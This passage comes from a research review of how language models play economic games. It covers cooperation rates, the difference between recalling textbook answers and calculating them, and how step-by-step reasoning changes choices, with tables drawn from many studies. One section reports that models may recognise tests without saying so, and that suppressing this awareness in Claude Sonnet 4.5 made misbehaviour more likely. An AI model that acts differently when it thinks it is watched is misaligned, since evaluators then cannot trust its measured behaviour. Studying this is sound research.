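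GPT-5 Nano came closer to the textbook equilibrium and would have earned less. With the payoffs in Affonso's standard version (5, 3, 1 and 0), a model playing ten rounds against either tit-for-tat or grim trigger earns 14 points by always defecting, 30 by always cooperating, and 32 by defecting only in round ten. Always cooperating therefore earns only 2 points less than defecting in round ten alone, while following backward induction from the start earns 18 less.

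Affonso suggests that the newest Claude models treat cooperation as an end in itself, but accepts that they may just not have applied backward induction. The second explanation is less plausible for round ten than for earlier rounds, because a player in the last round doesn't need backward induction and only has to notice that the game is ending and that defection earns more. Asking the models which choice would earn the most, before asking them to choose, would help to show which explanation is right.

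Even if these models value cooperation, a simple concern for the other player's points doesn't explain their play. With these payoffs, a player who values those points enough to cooperate with a cooperator should be even more willing to cooperate with a defector. But Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever cooperated after a defection, so reciprocity describes its behaviour better than altruism does.

### Pretraining or later training

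Affonso attributes the models' similar skill to the mathematics and logic that all developers include in pretraining, and their different cooperation rates to each developer's later training. This is a reasonable guess, and it would mean that textbooks had taught the models to solve games without making them selfish. But the survey tested only finished models. Developers also differ in pretraining data and model size, either of which could affect cooperation. The similar skill could equally come from later training, since most developers now use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. GPT-5 Mini and Nano are also reasoning models, and reasoning may reduce cooperation.

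The paper also calls the developer's identity the main predictor of cooperation. A calculation from the 25 published rates attributes about 40% of the variance between models to the developer, but sorting the same models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Most of the pattern comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so knowing that a model comes from one of these two companies does little to help predict whether it will cooperate.

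A better test would have versions of one model from several stages of its training play the same games against the same opponents. Researchers could do this with an open family such as Olmo 3. The survey does show that exposure to game theory in pretraining is not enough to make a finished model self-interested, though later training may have hidden some of the exposure's effect.

### Limits to the models' skill

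Earlier models were better at defecting than at coordinating. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models, all released by 2023, in ten-round games. In one prisoner's dilemma, the opponent defected in the first round and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When the researchers told it in advance what the opponent would do, it defected from the start, which was the selfish best response because the opponent would cooperate in the later rounds whatever GPT-4 did. GPT-4o, released a year later, reciprocated cooperation 98% of the time in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The games and prompts differed, but OpenAI's models had apparently become more cooperative before the shifts that Affonso describes.

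GPT-4's unforgiving play was also easy to alter. It started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

GPT-4 did worse in the "battle of the sexes". In this game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they go to the same place, the one who gets their favourite scores 10 and the other scores 7. If they go to different places, both score nothing. Human players often take turns. When Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a partner that alternated between football and ballet, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. It scored 10 in five of the ten rounds and nothing in the others, for a total of 50 points. Following the partner's pattern would have earned it 85.

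GPT-4's play here was neither generous nor intelligently selfish. When asked to predict its partner's next move, it answered correctly from the fifth round onwards, but it didn't use those predictions when choosing its own moves. Asking it for a prediction before each choice improved its coordination, including with human partners.

Later models still missed some simple strategies. The beauty contest is much simpler than usual with only two players, because the lower number always wins. If one player picks 10 and the other 40, the average is 25 and two thirds of it is about 17, which is closer to 10. No choice can beat 0, whatever the other player does. Alekseenko and colleagues gave this version to five models from 2024, and none identified 0 as the best choice. GPT-4o picked 24 on average against economics undergraduates. People also do badly in this version. In the original experiment,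 only 10% of students and 37% of the audience at academic conferences on economics and decision-making chose 0.

In May 2026, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues found in *Not Yet* that people outperformed language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their forces among several battlefields. Affonso's survey includes Colonel Blotto among the games in which models supposedly converge on rational play, but models can score similarly to one another and still all lose to people.

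### How deeply models expect people to reason

The ordinary beauty contest, with many players, is better evidence of how well models expect others to reason, though not of how selfish they expect them to be. Alekseenko and colleagues recreated 16 experiments that other researchers had run with people. They described the opponents to each model and collected 50 answers per experiment. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often play "too smart" and lose because they expect people to be more logical than they are.

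The evidence for this is mixed. Most of the models picked lower numbers than people had, but anyone who wants to win should do the same, because the winning number is half or two thirds of the average. The table compares the models' average picks with the approximate winning number. The figures come from an early version of the paper, which tested models from 2024.

| Opponents and target | People's average | Winning number | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
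|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, half the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 42.1 |
| Undergraduates, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 |

GPT-4o was within about 4 points of the winning number in all three contests with students, and in two of them it picked too high. Against game theorists, every model except Llama picked far too low. A pick of 5.9 makes sense only if the others average about 9, but the game theorists in the original experiment averaged 19. So these models predicted students fairly well but greatly overestimated how closely people who know the theory follow it. Similarly, among Sokolov and Libman's Russian economists, accepting mainstream theory was not associated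 with picking closer to the equilibrium.

The prompt may also explain the low picks. It told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same knowledge and intelligence, so a model facing game theorists may have been imitating one rather than predicting what one would pick. Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly did something similar in another of the experiments, where it explained that, as someone with a low score on a reasoning test, it tended to go with its first instinct.

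The published version of the study replaced some of these models with newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. Other studies reached different conclusions. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025), models reasoned at most one step ahead, which is less than people do. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that reasoning models did far better than others in such games and could outperform people. Whether models overestimate people probably depends on the model and on the information the prompt gives about the other players.

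### Preferences inferred from choices

A standard method in economics is to infer people's preferences from their choices instead of asking them. Homo economicus is supposed to choose consistently. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested whether models do too by asking twelve of them to choose between investments that differed in average return and risk.

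The models ranked the investments consistently and almost never chose one that was worse in every respect. All of them were risk-averse, to a degree that varied by developer. But moving an option within the list could change how strongly a model favoured it, and so could adding a third option that nobody should want. These effects mattered mainly when two options were about equally attractive. By this test, the models are close to the consistent chooser described in textbooks, but a consistent chooser can have any attitude towards other people.

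Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) examined that attitude directly in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve Board staff working paper. They gave ten open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, a version of the dictator game. Player A offers player B a share of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so A has no selfish reason to offer anything. Most of the models offered close to half. The size of the pot made no real difference, just as the payoffs had barely affected GPT-4o's cooperation.

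To describe these choices, Cook and colleagues estimated how much each model dislikes having more than the other player. For offers of up to half the pot, their formula amounts to

value = share kept − *g* × (share kept − share given)

where *g* is the strength of that dislike. Giving away one more percent of the pot costs the player one point and narrows the gap by two. Giving is therefore worthwhile if *g* is above 0.5, and a player with such a *g* should go on giving until the shares are equal. The human estimates that Cook and colleagues cite for aversion to inequality are just below 0.5. Eight of the nine models with estimates were between about 1.5 and 3.7. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, at about 0.2. The tenth model, Google's Gemma 3, had no estimate because it offered nothing every time.

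These preferences depended heavily on the role the prompt assigned. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the pot when it was advising player A, but offered about 44% when it was told to act as player A. Llama 4 Scout went from 1% to 45%. A company's negotiating agent is partly an adviser and partly a player, so the results from neither role reliably predict what it would do with the company's money.

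Offers also fell towards zero when Cook and colleagues rewrote the game as a currency trade in which a trader decides how large a discount to offer a buyer. The payoffs had the same structure, but both Llama 4 models offered nothing. Based on the models' written reasoning, the researchers think offers fell partly because the new wording no longer reminded the models of the academic literature. If so, knowing the literature had made them more generous. But a discount given for no reason is also not obviously kind, and a model that shares a windfall equally might see nothing unfair in selling at the market price.

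The models' explanations drew on both the experiments and the theory in that literature. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Gemma 3 justified offering almost nothing as "rational self-interest" and bet that the other player would "accept something rather than nothing". Both models reasoned as if they were playing the ultimatum game, where the proposer gets nothing if the other player refuses. In the game they were actually playing, the proposer would have kept the whole pot after a refusal.

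## Whether models recall textbook answers or work them out

Phi 4 and Gemma 3 may have recognised the famous ultimatum game and given the answer associated with it instead of working out the game they were given. The same could happen with the prisoner's dilemma. If a model defects because it recognises the game, it may act quite differently in a real negotiation that has the same incentives but doesn't look like a textbook problem. It should act the same way in both if it works out its best choice from the payoffs.

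### One dilemma in four versions

Experimenters try to separate recall from calculation by changing one feature of a game at a time. Neutral option labels, such as Affonso's J and F, replace the words "cooperate" and "defect" to test whether play depends on vocabulary. Changing the payoffs in a familiar story can make the well-known answer wrong, and a model that still gives that answer is ignoring the new payoffs. Presenting the same payoffs with a new story tests whether play follows the incentives or the setting. Games invented after a model's training rule out recall of the answer, but the model could still recall a general method.

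Suppose an experimenter gives a model the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with its usual name and payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), and then presents the same payoffs as a contract for a single order of parts. The supplier can use good steel or cheap steel, the buyer can pay in full or invent a complaint, and the payoffs are profits in thousands of dollars.

Two more versions keep the textbook wording but change the numbers. In one, R rises to 6 and S to 2. Cooperating is then the dominant strategy, because it earns 6 points against a cooperator, compared with 5 for defecting, and 2 against a defector, compared with 1. In the other, the experimenter swaps R and P, so mutual defection gives each player 3 points and mutual cooperation gives each 1. Defecting is then better even for a player who values the other's points as much as its own.

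| What drives the choice | Textbook dilemma | Supplier contract | Cooperation made dominant | R and P swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of "defect" | Defect | No clear prediction | Defect | Defect |
| Selfish calculation | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Generous calculation | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Cooperative habit | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

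The textbook dilemma alone can't distinguish recall from selfish calculation, or generosity from habit.

### Changing the words

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) removed the familiar features of the prisoner's dilemma step by step. Four open models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves, answering with only the name of an action. The original prompt named the game and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

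| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Not named, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Options called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated nearly every time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but much less when the options were labelled with shapes. A generous model should have kept cooperating under the new labels, so this looks like a habit tied to the word "Cooperate". Llama-3-8B played like homo economicus until the game's name was removed. Rescaling the payoffs then raised its cooperation rate from 51% to 100%, even though the incentives were unchanged. Its earlier defection therefore seems to have been recalled rather than worked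 out, although its play in the unnamed game varied widely from run to run.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tracked which action Llama-3-8B favoured at each of its 32 layers. It favoured "Defect" for about the first three quarters of them. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95%, before falling to 39% at the final layer. The late rise disappeared when the actions were called Circle and Square. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, also showed the rise, so in this model the tendency to cooperate began in pretraining and later training only adjusted it. Text that mentions the prisoner's dilemma may have taught the model to cooperate as well as to defect.

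### Changing the payoffs

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (October 2026) paired the prisoner's dilemma with the harmony game, in which cooperation is the dominant strategy. Models played 20 rounds against a scripted partner, and each player invested in a green or a blue project. The table gives the model's own points in both games.

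| Model's choice and partner's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony game |
|---|---|---|
| Green, green | 5 | 8 |
| Green, blue | 2 | 7 |
| Blue, green | 7 | 7 |
| Blue, blue | 3 | 3 |

In the harmony game, green earns 1 point more than blue if the partner chooses green, and 4 more if the partner chooses blue. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which don't reason step by step before answering, chose green only about 60% of the time. These models had scored 100% on a quiz about the rules of the main experiment.

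The models don't seem to have been reciting "defect", because their choices followed the partner's reputation and earlier moves. That makes sense in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but not here. After its partner chose blue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that choosing blue too would guarantee it at least 7 points, but it would have earned 3 if the partner had chosen blue again.

The reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 chose green every time. With partners that followed an exploitative strategy, the same models cooperated only about 18% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma but 100% of the time in the harmony game, so they must have been responding to the payoffs. That difference makes it unlikely that they chose green out of a cooperative habit, which would have produced the same score.

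Affonso thought last-round cooperation might come from a failure to reason backwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round with generous partners, and GPT-5.2 never did. Since both models could identify a dominant option in the harmony game, Claude's cooperation looks more like a preference than a mistake.

It is less clear that reasoning caused the improvement. The newer models also differ from the older ones in size, training data and safety training. When de Melo and colleagues set the newer models' thinking effort to its minimum, the models still chose green in all but one round, so the ability may come from training and need little deliberation during play. None of the six open models the researchers tested reached full cooperation, although some were reasoning models.

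Smaller models show clearer signs of having memorised experiments. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* made cooperation the dominant strategy in every round of a ten-round dilemma. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds. The payoffs did not reward this, but it resembles the late drop in cooperation usually seen among people. Three of the ten models with usable results defected in the last round in this way.

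The same study altered the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejected an offer got 40 points out of 100. A self-interested responder should then reject anything below 40. Only one of twelve models, a small reasoning model called R1-Distill, did so reliably. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Its cut-off was close to a third of the total, roughly the same as people's in the original game.

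However, a model that fails to calculate isn't always recalling a textbook answer. Two models behaved in ways that no textbook recommends. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate in the ordinary dilemma fell by 58 percentage points when the experimenter listed the two actions in the opposite order.

### Changing the story

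*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), an early experiment, combined four games with five settings, such as a diplomatic summit, a meeting of chief executives and a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times per model. GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the setting than on the game, while the reverse was true of GPT-4. But GPT-4 mostly sorted the games into two groups, tending to cooperate in the stag hunt and the harmony game and to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, a game in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

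GPT-4's explanations often described other games as versions of the prisoner's dilemma. When the players were described as friends, it cooperated in all four games and cited the long-term relationship, although the description of the game gave it no reason to. GPT-4 therefore seems to have recognised broad types of game, but a story about friendship was enough to override the type of game in its choices.

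For *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had a model write 6,000 stories based on one prisoner's dilemma. The stories described the consequences of each choice, usually without numbers. GPT-4o cooperated 72% of the time with allies and 44% of the time with enemies. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 75% of stories about twenty-first-century world politics and 26% of those about sport.

These differences are large, but some of them may be reasonable responses to different incentives. In one of the published stories, two ancient empires each choose whether to arm or invest in their economies. Both get "moderate growth" whether they both arm or both invest, so the story isn't a prisoner's dilemma. A reader may also assume that betraying an ally has consequences the story leaves out, even though the researchers told the models to ignore the future.

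In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 490 prisoner's dilemmas about serious risks. In one, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Each dilemma involves a single decision and states how the player ranks the outcomes. Several of the models also appear in Affonso's survey of games with neutral labels.

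| Model | Cooperation in Affonso's games | Cooperation in the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 9% |

A self-interested calculation could explain Gemini 3 Pro's seemingly contradictory results in the two experiments. It stopped cooperating in the last of Affonso's ten rounds, and a single decision is like a last round because no more rounds follow.

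It can't explain how GPT-5 Mini and Nano played. They hardly ever cooperated in the bare games, where cooperating early can benefit a player, but cooperated in about half or more of the stories, where it can't. One would expect this if developers had rewarded equilibrium answers and the habit appeared only in games that look like exercises. But the stories also involve harm to other people, which safety training teaches models to avoid, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right. For a company choosing a negotiating agent, either explanation means a low cooperation rate in bare games is a poor guide to behaviour in realistic ones.

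Small changes in wording can affect cooperation more than the size of the payoffs does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested models that were told how similar they were to the other player. Changing the size of the payoffs hardly affected cooperation, but describing the players by their differences instead of their similarities reduced it. A model that ignores the size of the payoffs may still be calculating, since only their order makes defection dominant.

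### Games that no textbook contains

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs and called the options Circle and Square. Qwen2.5-72B played close to an exact equilibrium in 42% of the games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. Removing the familiar words did not reveal a general ability to find equilibria.

The results were better in the six random games that were social dilemmas. Qwen2.5-72B, which had always cooperated in the named prisoner's dilemma, cooperated at most 1% of the time in each of them. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that models fail to play the equilibrium because they react to certain words, not because they lack competence. Their conclusion fits Qwen2.5-72B's play in simple dilemmas but not the other games, where most of the models also lacked competence. The models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning,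 so the results are weak evidence about current models. Recon, the small model trained on economics problems, improved in games outside its training set, but several of those were standard games that could have appeared in its pretraining data.

In *General Social Agents*, the largest test with new games, Manning and Horton (2026) examined whether models could predict people's choices. They started from the 11–20 game, in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 units of money and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus of 20 units. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The choice shows roughly how many steps ahead a player reasons.

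Manning and Horton instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason to different depths. They used fewer than 200 human choices in the original game to find the best-matching mixture of copies, then tested that mixture on variants of the game. For comparison, they tried mixtures of historical figures and Myers-Briggs personality types, which could sometimes match people in one variant but failed in others.

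For the final test, the researchers varied the rules to define 883,320 games, nearly all of which were surely absent from any model's training text. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the theory-based agents assigned 1.38 times as much probability to people's actual choices as Nash equilibrium did. The ratio was 1.48 against a standard model of limited reasoning and 1.54 against GPT-4o with no special instructions.

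Nobody had played these games before, so the agents can't have been recalling how people played them. GPT-4o must have applied a general instruction about reasoning to new rules. But it needed the theory and the human data to do this well, and the agents improved more on its predictions without them than on any others they were compared with. Manning and Horton measured forecasts of other people, so their result concerns what GPT-4o expects of others and how well it predicts them, not what it would choose for itself. It also suggests that an agent trying to anticipate people would do better with a theory of limited reasoning than by assuming everyone plays the equilibrium.

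### Recognising the game and recognising a test

Recognising a game doesn't always change how a model plays it. In the stories by Robinson and Burden, models mentioned game theory or the prisoner's dilemma in 16.5% to 70.5% of their explanations, depending on the model, but their cooperation rates differed only slightly whether or not they mentioned either. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, whether a model could name the experiment when asked separately didn't predict how it played. So not every model reacts to the name of the prisoner's dilemma as Llama-3-8B does.

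A model might also behave differently because it realises that someone is testing it. Cobben and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning of ten models for signs of this, and found them in 0.34% of samples on average and in no more than 2% for any one model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few such remarks, but considers it likely that models recognise tests without writing it down, and adds that developers let outsiders see only part of most models' reasoning.

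Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence, and their results are mixed. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with remarks about being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which similar interventions changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied across models. It also cites Knecht and others, who added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers. The experiments by Anthropic and by Abdelnabi and Salem measured safety-related behaviour, not cooperation in games.

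## Whether step-by-step reasoning reduces cooperation

Training models to reason towards a best answer may also make them self-interested, whatever economics their training data contains. Among models from 2024 and early 2025, those that wrote out their reasoning before choosing usually cooperated much less than those that answered at once. Several newer reasoning models cooperate readily, though, so reasoning alone can't be enough to make a model selfish.

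### GPT-4o with and without extra steps

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play a one-round public goods game in a group of four. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them all into a pot, which the experimenters double and share equally. A player who contributes therefore loses 50 points, and each of the other three gains 50. The prompt didn't specify a goal. Each condition had 100 trials.

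GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered immediately. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. In another condition, telling GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and answer again reduced cooperation by 57.7%, to roughly 40%.

GPT-4o's weights were the same throughout, so the change came from what it wrote or read before its final answer. In one five-step example, it compared the outcomes of contributing and keeping, and its last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which was not part of the game's instructions. The reflection result is harder to interpret, because a request to answer again may suggest that the first answer was wrong.

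Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models, again with 100 trials per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the partner, who receives 200.

| Model | Share given in dictator game | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
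| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The Claude comparison is the cleanest because extended thinking is a setting on a single model. Turning it on made little difference to Claude's cooperation in the two social dilemmas. In the other pairs, the reasoning models had also been trained differently, so the largest drops in cooperation in the table could come from the training, the reasoning or both.

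In the OpenAI and Google pairs, gifts in the dictator game fell much less than cooperation did. Homo economicus would give nothing, but o1 gave 42 points on average. Lower trust could explain why such a generous player rarely cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player counts half of any lead over its partner as a loss. If it expects the partner to hand over the points, cooperating is worth 200 and defecting is worth 300 − 150 = 150. If it expects the partner to keep them, cooperating leaves it with nothing, while defecting leaves both players with 100. Part of the fall in cooperation may therefore come from expecting partners to be self-interested. Li and Shirado did not ask the models to predict what their partners would do, so their data can't show whether this is the case.

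In another game, a model could give up 6 points to punish a stranger who had taken points from somebody else, which homo economicus would never do. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%.

The researchers then had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds without knowing how long it would last. Groups of GPT-4o agents kept contributing nearly every time, while groups of o1 agents contributed about 20% of the time. The GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for the o1 groups. These figures are consistent with a group's total gain over keeping everything, which can't exceed 4,000. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. The o1 agents in these mixed groups earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but they also contributed more often than o1 agents did in all-o1 groups.

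### Sanctions and a second free-rider problem

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose one of two institutions and how many of its 20 tokens to put into that institution's pot. Members of one institution could then use a separate allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away.

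Sanctions can make contributing worthwhile, but somebody has to pay for them. If seven agents share a pot, a free-rider who gives nothing is about 15 tokens better off than if it had given all 20. To deter it, another agent has to spend six tokens to take 18 away from it. If the free-rider then contributes fully in the next round, each member receives about 4.6 tokens more, which leaves the punisher down 1.4 tokens and the five bystanders up 4.6 each. The punisher may recover its loss in later rounds, but the bystanders still do better, so a self-interested agent leaves the punishing to others, and if every agent does this, there is no threat to deter free-riding.

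Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the 2006 experiment on which the design was based. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 contributed between 13.7 and 14.9, and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. People punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite, so Llama matched the human level without relying much on the threat of punishment.

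o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, with 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This doesn't fit a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation. But it isn't good evidence of the opposite either, because the high setting had only one run, in which the agents swung between large contributions and almost none. The result for o1-preview, 9.2 tokens, also comes from a single run.

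The agents explained each decision in writing. In the sanction-free institution, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Agents whose cooperation declined over time cited Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than agents whose cooperation grew. But Llama also justified a full contribution partly as a way to increase the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". Its explanation also mentioned possible rewards from others, but the contribution itself lost tokens, because a pot shared by seven returns only 0.23 tokens to the contributor for each token put in. If Llama had calculated better, it might have contributed less without becoming any more selfish.

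### Small reasoning models that played like homo economicus

Lu and colleagues found an even more extreme result when OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini played their prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. Both models' cooperation rates were close to zero in every role except responder in the ultimatum game, where accepting the offer is in the player's self-interest. They also predicted little cooperation from others. GPT-4o stopped repaying cooperation only after training on 400 examples, whereas these models, which OpenAI had optimised for science, mathematics and programming, behaved like homo economicus with no special training in economics.

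However, the prompt told every model to maximise its points. GPT-4o largely ignored that instruction, so o3-mini and o4-mini may simply have been better at following it. The experiments by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are better evidence about self-interest because their prompts set no such goal.

### Newer models and partners with reputations

The reasoning models above all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. In October 2026, de Melo and colleagues reported results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, the reasoning models that had always cooperated in the harmony game. Before a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, the researchers told each model that its partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive reputation or no reputation. The partner then followed one of two scripts, regardless of its reputation. The generous script rewarded cooperation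 and often forgave defection. The extortionate script cooperated just often enough to encourage the model to keep cooperating, and exploited it in other rounds.

The models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Reputation had a smaller effect. They cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 41.5% with those who had a bad one. Overall, the three models cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time. Cooperation did not generally collapse in the newer generation of models. GPT-5.2 cooperated 54% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4o in the same design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated about as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

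When a partner with a bad reputation played generously, Claude usually defected briefly and then switched to cooperating. Gemini's stated reasoning for a similar switch was that 19 rounds remained, so it was worth risking a lower payoff now. A self-interested player could reason the same way, so the high cooperation rates don't show that the models were kind.

The models' choices in the last round show more about their aims. Claude always cooperated with generous partners, while GPT-5.2 never did. Distrust can't explain GPT-5.2's defections, because in one condition its average expectation that the partner would cooperate was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. In that round, Gemini cooperated with generous partners in 26 of 30 games if they had a good reputation and in 9 of 30 if they had a bad one, although it had already seen 19 rounds of their behaviour.

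Other recent results are mixed. In the survey by Affonso, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its standard version and 26.5% in its thinking version. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* told models how similar they were to the other player. It found that more reasoning effort brought their choices closer to a formal model of when similarity should lead to cooperation. To see why similarity could matter, suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *p*. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better if *p* is above five sevenths. A model that reasoned this way would cooperate more with a near-copy of itself than with a stranger.

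### Three accounts of the fall in cooperation

Reasoning may expose self-interest that was already there. On this view, the model's first reaction is to cooperate out of politeness, but after a few steps of calculation it finds that defecting serves its aims better. A second explanation is that reasoning retrieves textbook arguments. A model that writes about a payoff table at length is likely to bring up "dominant strategy" and "Nash equilibrium", because such discussions in its training texts use those terms. Third, training on problems with correct answers may teach models to maximise, a habit they then carry into games. Only the second explanation would make the fall in cooperation an effect of training on economics texts.

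GPT-4o's results favour the first two accounts, since it cooperated less after writing more steps, with no training in between. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) made similar comparisons over up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. When it could see the last 80 rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it in the game where reasoning reduced its cooperation the most. In the other three games, it cooperated 100% of the time while reasoning.

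The fall in cooperation also doesn't look like skilled self-interest, because patient selfish players can do much better by cooperating when there is a 99% chance of another round. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gave models more room to list past defections, which made retaliation easier to justify. When they replaced most of the history shown to the models in a trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, cooperation largely recovered.

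Li and Shirado combine a version of the first account with the third. They think training on human feedback made models generous in their first response, and that reasoning methods may have a zero-sum bias because they originated in programs that play poker. The poker explanation is speculative, since a method's history can affect a model only through its training data or rewards. If human feedback made models generous, they should be less cooperative before they are trained as assistants, but two studies suggest the opposite. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the base version of Llama-3-8B lacked the assistant version's final shift towards defection.

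The other study, *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), tested seven families of open models after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example responses, and after a further stage that rewarded preferred or correct responses. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. Every copy wrote a rationale before choosing, so any differences between stages should come from training. The table shows how often the copies contributed in a public goods game that returned 0.8 tokens to every player for each token contributed.

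| Model family | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After the further stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 98.6% | 35.6% | 3.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.8% | 40.7% | 34.1% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 98.5% | 50.6% | 45.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.3% | 8.5% | 16.1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 16.8% | 63.9% | 50.7% |
| InternLM2-7B | 36.9% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | 47.9% | 56.8% | 90.6% |

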